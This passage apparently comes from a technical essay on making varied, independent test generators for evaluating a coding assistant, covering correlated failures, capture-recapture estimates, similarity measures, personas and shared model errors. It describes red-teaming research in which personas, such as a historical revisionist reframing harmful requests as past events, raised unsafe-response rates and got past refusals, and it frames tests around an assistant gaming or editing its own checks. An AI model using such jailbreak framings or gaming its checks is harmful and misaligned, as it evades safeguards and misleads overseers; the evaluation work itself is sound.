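*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that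 the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 inputs with more than one failure.

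Different teachers and campuses didn't prevent this. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from Irvine failed on 936. By chance, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which students could do by measuring the angle at one point. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs.

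Knight and Leveson caution that they studied one small application and that most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. They also suggest that ordinary debugging may catch one-off mistakes more easily, which would make shared faults a larger proportion of those that remain. Something similar could happen with generated tests. If developers fix whatever their first suite catches, the faults left in the model will be the ones that suite is bad at catching, and running more tests from the same generator will give false reassurance.

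Using several versions helped a lot in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that, in their data, groups of three programs that voted were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were worse than some single programs. The experiment has often been used to argue against having several versions at all, but its results don't support going that far.

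### A second generator with different blind spots

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers found the same things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If two teams use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the formula becomes

chance that both fail = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

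The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if the methods failed independently. Littlewood and Miller present negative covariance as a theoretical possibility. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues expect the covariance between program versions to be positive in practice, but note that even then two different methods should generally beat one method used twice, if they are equally reliable.

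Finding faults may offer more room for such differences than writing programs does. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same equations to fault finding, using data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers had planted eight faults in each of two programs. Twenty-seven students looked for them by reading the code, and 36 others by running tests. In the second program, 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 78% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

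From these figures they calculated what pairs of people would miss. In the second program, two code readers would miss 25.3% of the faults and two testers 32.9%, but one of each would miss 17.9%, which is less than the 21.7% that independence predicts. In the first program, the difficulties had a slight positive correlation, and the mixed pair still did best, missing 19.9% compared with 23.5% for two readers and 28.2% for two testers. So a second generator can be worth adding even if its difficulties aren't negatively correlated with the first's. Ma and colleagues likewise found that mixing random tests from two language models often beat using either model alone.

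A less correlated source of tests still has to be reasonably good. Suppose a batch of tests from a chat model misses each fault with probability 0.2, so that two independent batches together miss 4% of faults. If a batch from a base model misses each fault with probability 0.7, because many of its tests are unusable, then replacing the second chat model batch with it would leave 14% of faults uncaught. The base model could make up for this only by catching faults that the chat model almost never catches, and this example has none because the chat model misses every fault with the same probability of 0.2. For a fair comparison, an evaluator should let the cheaper generator write more tests until both batches cost the same, or until both work about equally well alone.

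When several generators are equally good, both alone and in combination, it is best to spread the batches among them as evenly as possible. With three generators and five batches, a split of two, two and one beats a split of three, one and one. This result by Littlewood and Miller is consistent with the even division of seeds among models described earlier, but real generators will rarely be so well matched.

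### Counting what nobody found

Suppose a thorough test suite for the coding assistant should include 20 situations, such as a missing check, a check that contradicts the instructions, and a user who asks for a quick fix and never reads the code. Two generators each cover 14 of these situations, 12 of them the same, so together they cover 14 + 14 − 12 = 16.

The first generator misses six of the 20 situations, and the second reaches 70% of all 20. If their misses were independent, the second would reach about four of those six, for a total of about 18. Here it reaches only two, for a total of 16. With the same 70% coverage, it could have reached all six, and the pair would have covered all 20.

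The evaluator doesn't know that there are 20, but could try to estimate the total with *capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population. In general, the estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number caught both times.

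For the two generators, this gives 14 × 14 / 12, or about 16.3 situations. The evaluator has already seen 16, so the suite looks almost complete, but it is missing a fifth of the situations it needs. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small numbers, also gives 16.3. Both estimates are too low because the second generator's 14 situations are not a fair sample of all the situations. The first generator's tests include 12 of those 14, or 86%, but only 70% of all the situations. The more alike the two generators are, the larger the overlap will be and the more complete the suite will look.

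Software engineers have used this method for decades to estimate how many defects remain after inspectors have read through a program, treating each inspector's list as a catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an error in the opposite direction. An earlier study had counted the links between parts of a text by searching for citations by label and then by name. Writers usually need only one of the two, so the lists overlapped very little and the estimated total was too high. Two generators with very different strengths would also inflate the estimate. If each reached 14 of the 20 situations but they shared only eight, they would cover all 20 between them, and the estimate would be 24.5.

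Overlap can also mislead when neither generator has copied from the other, because some situations are easier to think of and both will find those first. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites this as a known reason why classical capture-recapture estimates are too low. The paper uses capture-recapture to count AI agents' actions that are missing from incomplete logs, and mentions that others have used it to judge how complete a language model's security audit is.

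A third generator would help somewhat, since the evaluator could estimate how strongly the generators in each pair depend on each other. But the evaluator would still need an assumption about the situations all three missed, and could not test it with data from those generators.

In Theodoro's simulations, each estimate came with a range that should contain the true count 95% of the time, and it did when the logs lost records at random. The simulations then increased the losses of records of a kind that one of the three sources could never detect. With a tenth more of these losses, the range contained the true count only 65% of the time, and with a fifth more, only 19%. The ranges hardly widened, so the results would not have revealed the error.

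*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for putting an upper limit on the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid no matter when the tester decides to stop. An evaluator can use it to decide when further tests from the same source are no longer worth the money. But if the source is a generator that never writes a request without checks, a low limit means only that the generator's next request probably won't reveal anything new. The evaluator needs a list from another source, such as records of real users' requests, to find out about the four missing situations.

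## Diversity measured in the generated text

Most evaluators have no external list of the situations their tests should cover. Measuring how similar the tests are to each other is much easier because it requires only the texts, and many comparisons of base models, chat models and personas do this.

The usual measure starts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little in common. The similarity is then averaged over every pair of texts in the set, and a lower average means more variety. The averages depend on the embedding model and the kind of text, so they are only comparable within one experiment.

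### Base models and personas on the same scale

Zhu and colleagues studied both base models and personas. They had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B write emails, newsgroup posts, school maths problems, and coding questions that ask for the correct output of a described program. Every prompt contained three examples. They generated 500 emails, 500 posts and 1,000 of each kind of question. They compared spam emails only with other spam, and legitimate emails only with other legitimate ones.

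They tried personas and other prompting methods on GPT-4o instead, because Llama's chat model often went off track when the instructions became more complicated.

| Generator and method | Emails | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.350 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 0.450 | 0.421 |
| GPT-4o, same prompt each time | 0.574 | 0.427 |
| GPT-4o, personas | 0.580 | 0.308 |
| GPT-4o, several texts in one reply | 0.363 | 0.347 |
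| GPT-4o, different examples each time | 0.511 | 0.463 |

The base model's average was about 0.1 lower than the chat model's on both tasks. The base model ran at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, so the comparison probably understates the difference.

The best way to see the effect of personas is to compare GPT-4o with and without them. They made no difference on emails. On maths problems, they lowered the average similarity from 0.427 to 0.308, slightly below the base model's. But Zhu and colleagues found that these problems vary mostly in "flavor text", and that kind of variation still lowers the average similarity.

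On emails, asking GPT-4o for several different texts in one reply worked better than using personas and came close to the base model. This method needs no list of persona descriptions and no access to a base model, so an evaluator could reasonably try it first.

The newsgroup task allowed a more direct check because the model chose one of 20 newsgroups for each post. In 500 posts, the base model chose 19 of them, all except a miscellaneous religion group. The chat model chose 14, or 12 according to a figure caption that gives its coverage as 60%. A newsgroup that the chat model chose 1% of the time would have had only a 0.7% chance of never appearing in 500 posts. The chat model therefore almost certainly chose each of the missing groups less than 1% of the time, and another few hundred posts might not have included them.

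The order reversed on the coding questions, where the base model copied phrases from its examples. The base model averaged 0.468 in the main results and 0.477 in the appendix, compared with 0.389 for the chat model. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter versions showed the same reversal, with 0.468 for the base model and 0.416 for the chat model. This task is the closest of the four to writing tests for a coding assistant, so the results for emails and maths may not carry over to such tests.

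Some variety can also be lost when a chat model rewrites the drafts. Rewriting left the maths problems as varied as before, but when Llama's chat model rewrote the emails, their average similarity rose from 0.350 to 0.406, more than half of the way to the figure for emails it wrote itself. GPT-4o's rewrites left the emails' similarity almost unchanged, at 0.356, but raised that of the newsgroup posts from 0.162 to 0.285, higher than for posts written by the Llama chat model itself. It makes sense to measure a set's diversity again after rewriting it.

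### Other comparisons of base and chat models

Kang and colleagues compared base models with their chat or reasoning versions in seven pairs from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model wrote the next message eight times for each of 1,024 Reddit conversations. This measures how many ways a model can respond to a single situation, which is narrower than what Zhu and colleagues measured.

In all seven pairs, the base model's eight messages had less in common in wording and meaning than its counterpart's. The base models also scored higher on the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many distinct texts a set effectively contains. Eight copies of one message would score 1, and eight messages with nothing in common would score 8. The score resembles the effective number of independent tests in Kish's correction, but it counts distinct texts, and two distinct texts may still catch the same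 fault.

A model that writes nonsense could also score high for variety, so Kang and colleagues compared the generated messages with ones people had written, using a measure called MAUVE. It clusters all the texts by their embeddings and compares how the two sets are spread over the clusters. A score of 1 means the sets are indistinguishable, and a model scores lower if it leaves out things people write or writes things they don't. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on all three collections of conversations for which the researchers report MAUVE, and the chat models scored much lower. So for short conversational messages, much of the base models' extra variety was the kind that real users have.

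*EPSVEC* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating data that protects people's privacy, found much the same with film reviews by Llama 3.1 8B. The chat model used far fewer different three-word openings than real reviewers did, and the share of new openings dropped quickly as it wrote more. When given the same two example reviews, the base model scored 28.6 out of 100 on MAUVE and the chat model scored 0.8. These scores can't be compared with the 0.95, because MAUVE depends heavily on its settings, and with the settings used here even one set of real reviews scored only 89.3 against another.

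A score of 28.6 is still far from 89.3, and it depended heavily on the two examples, which the researchers had picked by how closely they resembled real reviews. With two examples picked without that step, the base model's score fell to 11.4, below the 19.2 it got with no examples.

The choice of base model mattered as well. When four base models each wrote business reviews from two examples, their scores ranged from 27.0 for Gemma 3 4B to 72.7 for Olmo 3 7B. An evaluator who switches to a base model could gain a lot or fairly little, depending on which one is available.

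Banayeeanzade and colleagues also had a language model assess writing quality, and it judged the chat model's reviews better than the real ones. Real reviews are often untidy and mix praise with complaint. The chat model's reviews were so clearly positive or negative that a classifier trained on real reviews sorted them almost perfectly. A judge like this would therefore be a poor filter for simulated users' messages.

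*Think Less, Label Better* (Shi, Macdonald and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest gap in similarity and also gives the strongest reason for concern about quality. The study used a base model and a chat model to generate questions and answers about power failures in mobile phone networks. The base model's questions had an average similarity of 0.35, and the chat model's 0.65. But technical documents supported only 13 of the base model's 386 question-and-answer pairs, compared with 303 of the chat model's 394. At those rates, getting 300 usable pairs would take about 8,900 drafts from the base model and 390 from the chat model.

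Those figures are probably too pessimistic for test writing, because most of the checks concerned the answer and someone testing an assistant only needs the question. The two models also differed in size, though the base model was larger. Even so, the example shows how a low average can mislead, since off-topic questions make the set look more varied.

### Whether chat models lose anything useful

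Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that chat models lose much less variety than these scores suggest. In their view, the training that turns a base model into an assistant appears to reduce variety because it removes poor responses and packs the content of several responses into one.

One of their examples is a question about what medicine to take for a cold. A base model's five responses included one that recommended a common painkiller, one about rest and fluids, one that warned against antibiotics, and one that was a fragment of computer data. The chat model gave a single long answer that listed medicines, recommended rest and fluids, and mentioned that antibiotics don't work on colds. Five such answers would look very similar, but any one of them would contain most of what was in the base model's five.

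They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 434 questions on disputed subjects and 50 other open-ended questions. For the disputed questions, they measured the share of word stems that two responses to the same question had in common. The average was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, whose responses were also about eleven times as long. Longer texts are likely to share more words regardless of topic, so length alone may explain some of the difference.

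They then looked for useful content that the chat model had dropped. On the open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base model response was and how much of it the chat model's response already covered. Responses with a lot of new content were generally unhelpful, and helpful ones mostly repeated content from the chat model's response. On the disputed questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides much more often.

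The argument about quality partly applies to tests, since off-topic drafts are waste, as the telecom questions show. But GPT-4 was rating helpfulness, and a user's message doesn't have to be helpful. "its broken again, fix pls" would get the lowest mark as an answer, but it could be an excellent test of whether a coding assistant looks for the real problem or just gets the checks to pass.

The part about packing several responses into one applies less well, because a request can't both include checks and leave them out. A generator could put five difficulties into one long request, but if the assistant failed, the evaluator wouldn't know which one was responsible. The evaluator might also never find out how the assistant handles one of them alone.

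Still, the argument suggests that a chat model can often come up with varied situations when asked for many at once, and Zhu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o fit this. The average similarity was 0.574 when GPT-4o wrote one email at a time and 0.363 when it wrote several in one reply. An evaluator could ask a chat model for a list of 50 situations and then have it write a separate request for each one.

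Lake and colleagues studied a small model from 2023 and left out coding questions, partly because the answers to such questions tend to be narrow. Their evidence is a good reason to doubt that chat models have lost the knowledge needed to write varied tests. But it doesn't help an evaluator who sends the same short prompt 300 times and gets much the same request back each time.

### How much personas change

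Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, asked whether detailed personas produce more varied text than brief ones. They took 100 descriptions from PersonaHub and made a short version of each by keeping only its first clause, so a PR manager who specializes in influencers became "a PR manager". Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 then responded to 100 creative writing prompts as each persona.

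One measure was the compression ratio, or how much a set of responses shrank when compressed, as in a zip file. Repetitive text compresses more, so a higher ratio means less variety. DeepSeek's ratio was 2.36 without personas, 2.30 with short ones and 2.27 with detailed ones. Llama's was 2.77 without personas and 2.71 with either kind. Personas therefore made the wording slightly more varied, and the extra detail added almost nothing.

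Only one measure in the main comparison was meant to capture meaning. On that measure, DeepSeek scored the same with and without personas, and Llama's responses were very slightly more alike with personas. In a separate comparison, DeepSeek's responses to the same prompt with a detailed persona and with a short one had an average cosine similarity of 0.79.

Limiting response length increased the measured diversity of Llama's text more than personas did. Without a persona, telling Llama to write no more than a person had written for the same prompt lowered its ratio from 2.77 to 2.57. Comparisons of diversity can therefore be misleading if one method produces longer texts than another.

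Kambhatla and colleagues also found that the level of detail in the persona made less difference in longer prompts. They think detailed instructions override the persona. This could be a problem for testing a coding assistant, because the brief has to specify files, checks and a format, and the persona may be a small part of the prompt.

The study also looked at existing collections of requests to assistants, which are closer to tests than creative writing is. Two collections that models wrote from PersonaHub personas were more repetitive than two that people wrote, on all five measures. The study included no collection that models wrote without personas, so this doesn't settle whether the personas reduced repetition.

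Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, found much larger gains from personas. They had three models write abusive or trolling comments in Reddit threads, to test systems that detect such comments. Each model wrote 3,000 comments with personas and 3,000 without. Llama 3.1 70B used 6,776 different words with personas and 4,044 without, and its comments with personas shared fewer phrases and were spread more evenly over the kinds of harm. The other two models also improved on nearly every measure.

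The contents of these personas may be part of the explanation. Each had a biography, a list of favourite forums, and a strategy for causing trouble, such as shocking people with a sensitive subject, along with examples of that strategy. Lee and colleagues assigned the strategies at random from a list of six, so they had partly built in the more even spread of harms. The personas also included instructions on what to do, which PersonaHub's job descriptions mostly lack. But the tasks were also very different, so this comparison can't show that the strategies made the difference. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list may miss strategies that real users invent.

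In one part of the experiment, the personas also got around refusals. When GPT-4o had to write four kinds of abuse without a persona, it often refused, and the whole set contained only 152 different words. With personas, the set contained 2,152. This helps an evaluator whose generator refuses to write tests, but it is a different benefit from getting more varied tests out of a generator that already complies.

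### Expert personas, ordinary users and the number of personas

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added the personas described earlier, including the political strategist and the yoga instructor, to an existing automatic method for rewriting harmful requests. It tested the rewritten requests on GPT-4o, and Deng and colleagues repeated the work in 2026 with six target models. The table gives the share of requests that drew an unsafe response, followed by a diversity score, which is higher when the requests have fewer words in common.

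| Persona | 2025: unsafe responses | 2025: diversity | 2026: unsafe responses | 2026: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist (expert) | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| New expert generated to suit the request | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
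| New user generated to suit the request | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

Both expert personas drew more unsafe responses each time, but they also made the requests more alike. The political strategist, for example, turned every request into something about a campaign. The revisionist succeeded by moving requests into the past, such as by asking how someone could have done a thing in the 1920s. Because that one trick worked repeatedly, the many failures this persona found may have been of only a few kinds.

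The results for the two ordinary-user personas are less consistent. In 2025, both drew slightly more unsafe responses than the method without personas and had slightly lower diversity scores. In 2026, both drew slightly fewer unsafe responses, and only the yoga instructor increased diversity. Two personas are too few to conclude much about ordinary users.

The 2025 paper nevertheless describes user personas as producing more diverse requests, mainly on the basis of a different measure. The researchers calculated how the vector of each successful request differed from that of the original request, then how much these differences varied. The stay-at-home mother persona scored 1.85, compared with 1.65 without a persona. Its successful requests departed from the originals in more varied ways, even though the full set of requests shared about as many words as the set produced without a persona.

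Generating a new persona to suit each request improved both columns in both years. The 2025 experiment used 200 different expert personas, so it comes close to comparing 200 personas with one. But the new personas were also chosen to fit their requests, so the improvement could come from the number of personas or from their fit. Kambhatla and colleagues used 100 personas throughout, and Lee and colleagues compared having personas with having none. None of these experiments changes only the number of personas, for example from 10 to 100, so they can't show where the gains from adding personas level off.

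Average similarity would be a poor way to find out. Suppose that two requests from the same persona have a similarity of 0.6 and two from different personas have a similarity of 0.4. If a large set is divided equally among k personas, a fraction 1/k of the pairs come from the same persona, so the average is about

0.4 + 0.2/k

This measure is 0.60 with one persona, 0.42 with ten and 0.402 with a hundred. It barely changes after the first ten, and it would change just as little if each of the other ninety personas had added a previously untested situation.

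### Varied texts and new situations

An average over all pairs is also insensitive to rare tests, which may be the ones that matter most. Suppose that 1,000 requests have an average similarity of 0.42, and the evaluator replaces ten of them with requests about an assistant that can edit its own checks overnight. Only about 2% of pairs include a new request, so if those pairs have a similarity of 0.20, the average falls only to about 0.416. An evaluator would probably dismiss that change as noise, although the ten requests may be the only ones that can show which of the two possible goals the coding assistant has.

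The *type-token ratio*, which is the number of different words in a set divided by the total number of words, can be high even when the vocabulary is small, though people often read a high ratio as a sign of a rich vocabulary. In Lee and colleagues' main comparisons, the highest ratio, 0.367, came from the set in which GPT-4o often refused to write and used only 152 different words. With personas, the ratio fell to 0.056 while the vocabulary grew fourteenfold.

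Some researchers have checked whether more varied text is also more useful, usually by training a model on it. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* did this because embeddings give only indirect evidence.

This 2026 paper compares two sets of 51 dialogues for training a model to turn conversations into structured records. One set is plain, and the other was generated with more variation. The plain set raised the model's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points, and the varied set by 12.3.

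The film reviews, however, show that a very large difference in variety on one measure can matter very little for a particular use. The base model's reviews scored 28.6 on MAUVE and the chat model's scored 0.8. Banayeeanzade and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on real reviews, and the two classifiers were right 86.3% and 84.4% of the time, respectively. The paper's full method also adjusts the model's internal activity to bring its writing closer to real reviews. With that method, the base model still scored far higher on MAUVE, but the chat model's reviews produced the better classifier.

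Testing a model also differs from training one, because even near duplicates can catch different faults in a test. Lee and colleagues plotted the embeddings of their harmful comments and marked which ones four detection systems had caught. Many of the missed comments lay close to harmful comments of a familiar kind. Removing near duplicates to make the set more varied could easily have discarded the comments that exposed the detectors' weaknesses.

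An evaluator would do better to count topics directly, as Zhu and colleagues did with newsgroups. For the coding assistant, the evaluator could record five facts about each request: whether it comes with checks, whether the checks agree with the instructions, whether they cover the whole job, whether the assistant can edit them, and whether the user will read the code. Three of these questions don't arise when there are no checks, which leaves 18 combinations. A set of 300 requests could have a very low average similarity, with users from many professions and tasks in a dozen programming languages, and still include only two of the 18 combinations.

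## How alike the outputs and errors of different developers' models are

An evaluator who adds a second developer's model hopes it will write requests the first wouldn't. It may not, because the two models probably share much of their training text. Some researchers have studied this by giving many models the same open-ended prompt and comparing what they write. Others have checked whether models make the same mistakes.

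### Similar answers to the same prompt

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of models' writing. The researchers took 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a metaphor involving time or a motto about success and wealth. More than 70 models each wrote 50 responses to every prompt, and the main results cover 25 of the models. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between responses to the same prompt.

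Each model often gave similar responses to the same prompt. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 responses to a prompt was above 0.8. Responses from different models were only somewhat less alike, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. The table shows how similar each model's responses were to one another for four models from different developers.

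| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Models from the same developer were not always more alike than models from different developers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses were as close to DeepSeek-V3's as to those of Claude 3 Opus, from the same company. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may draw on the same data or train on text that other models wrote, but they didn't test either explanation.

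In a smaller experiment with 42 models, paraphrasing the prompt made responses only slightly less similar. Average similarity was 0.82 between responses to the same wording and 0.78 between responses to different wordings. Rephrasing the brief for each generator is therefore unlikely to make their outputs much more varied.

### What a fair comparison would be

Comparing a similarity of 0.8 with the 0.1 to 0.2 found for responses to unrelated prompts can exaggerate how alike the models are. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a format, so they would score far above 0.2 even if two strangers had written them. Jiang and colleagues describe the lower figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

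In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The responses came from 43 of the original models. When the researchers grouped responses by their embeddings, on 50 prompts, the different-idea pairs had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% exceeded 0.8. When a language model sorted responses by idea, on 15 prompts, the median was 0.70 and 20% exceeded 0.8. So a similarity score above 0.8 doesn't establish that two responses contain the same idea.

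In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times as many. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this effect is real and survives their critique. But it is weaker evidence about different developers than it seems, because the 61% comes from pairs written by the same model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of many models. Some gap was also inevitable, because pairs picked for having different ideas will be less alike than pairs that include some repeated ideas, and people repeat one another's ideas too.

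To find out whether models' answers are less varied than people's, researchers need a baseline of human answers to the same prompts, in a similar format. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different developer. In one test, participants list creative uses for an ordinary object such as a fork. The average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) was 0.738 between two people's lists and 0.459 between two models' lists. The models were also more alike than the people on the other two tests. When the researchers kept only one-word answers, to rule out differences in phrasing, the gap was smaller, with average distances of 0.850 for people and 0.708 for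 models.

So models from seven developers varied less than people did, at least on these short tests. Wenger and Kenett also compared these models with five from the Llama family, using a longer list of objects. The average distance was 0.445 across developers and 0.441 within the family. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest difference, but it gives no sign of a large one.

An evaluator deciding whether to pay for a second developer's model needs a different baseline, which is another batch from the first model. On Jiang and colleagues' figures, a second batch from GPT-4o would have a similarity of 0.88 to the first, compared with 0.81 for a batch from DeepSeek-V3 and 0.75 for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 0.75 isn't far above the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. By this comparison, changing models adds variety, and how much depends on which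 model the evaluator adds. Some of the extra variety may only be a different writing style.

### Counting ideas instead of measuring similarity

Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors for time fell into two main groups, which described time as a river or as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which wrote a total of 750 metaphors. A language model recorded what each response compared time to. This method doesn't use embeddings, so it avoids the problems with similarity scores.

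A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and a sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver each appeared in between 13% and 19%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because some responses offered several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave only one, 85.1% used a river. In the earlier responses from 43 models, the figure was 90.2%, and a weaver appeared in only 3.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore reject the claim that the responses form two groups, but they did find one dominant answer shared across developers, with some rarer ones.

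This is the clearest evidence of convergence in either study, but time drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so a human sample might favour the same metaphor.

They also found that prompts can increase variety. One prompt told the model to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then take a different approach. Another asked it to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Across the 12 topics, these two prompts cut the most common idea's share of the responses that the labelling model could sort from 48% to about 35%. All five new prompts increased variety as measured by embeddings.

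However, the number of ideas hardly changed. It rose from 3.3 to 4.0 in a count that gives rare ideas little weight, and that rise could be chance. Many more responses also became hard to sort. For the coding assistant, an evaluator could tell the generator to avoid the request that most models would write. This is worth trying before opening an account with another provider because it costs almost nothing. It may spread the requests more evenly over situations the generator already covers without adding many new ones.

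### The same wrong answers

Questions with a correct answer make it possible to study shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public collections of multiple-choice results. One, from Stanford's HELM project, has 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. The other, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions.

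Two good models often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong and asked how often they chose the same wrong option. On HELM, which has three wrong options per question, random choices would agree a third of the time, but the average pair of models agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

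They then used a regression to estimate how much a shared developer and higher accuracy contributed to this agreement. On HELM, a shared developer added 2 percentage points, while accuracy had a much larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74% of their joint mistakes, compared with 60% for two average models. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared architecture 8, while the same increase in accuracy added about 5. This is a problem for pooling, because an evaluator would naturally pick the best model from each company, and those may be the models whose mistakes are most alike.

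In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues measured the models' errors against their own ratings. The errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The effect of coming from the same company was too small to distinguish from chance.

The comparison with random choices is too generous, though, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose one wrong option attracts 75% of mistaken answers and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two models that choose independently would then agree with probability

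0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² ≈ 0.59

This is almost exactly the HELM average. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, since two accurate models would both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for each question's difficulty or how close a wrong option is to being right.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used the same two sources to study the effect of question difficulty. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the chance of a correct answer from the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, then checked whether pairs of language models still agreed more than predicted. Most of the extra agreement shrank considerably, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted.

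That would suggest that different models' errors are fairly independent after all, but the difficulty estimates came from the same models' answers. If every model fails a question because of a gap in their shared training data, the method counts the question as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by starting with only OpenAI's models, which seemed to have no shared error. As they added other companies' models, shared error among OpenAI's models became visible. They conclude that the HELM data can't settle whether models' errors are independent. In the Hugging Face data, the models formed two groups that matched their origins better than their strengths in particular subjects, which they take as a sign of real shared error.

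An evaluator can work out what a pool of generators will miss without knowing why their failures coincide, since differences in difficulty alone make failures coincide, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. But the cause matters for choosing a remedy, because a generator with different training could help if the cause is a gap in shared data, but probably won't if the fault is hard for any test writer to find.

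### Forecasts that miss together

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of pairs of models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with outcomes that were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. By Kish's correction, three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 count as only about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro concludes that the models function as a single oracle with some noise.

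A serious flaw in this measure is that forecasters' errors can be correlated even when no one has made a mistake. If two people forecast a series of coin tosses and both sensibly say 50% every time, both have an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails, so their errors have a correlation of 1. Real questions are less random than coin tosses, but whenever an unlikely event happens, every reasonable forecaster will have a large error in the same direction.

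Spiro's results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The Metaculus crowd had an average squared error of 0.084, and the models had between 0.16 and 0.18. After removing each model's general lean towards "yes", the variance of the models' errors averaged about 0.16. If the crowd's forecasts were the best possible and each model departed from them independently, the models would still share the crowd's 0.084, so their errors would have a correlation of about 0.084 / 0.16, or 0.52.

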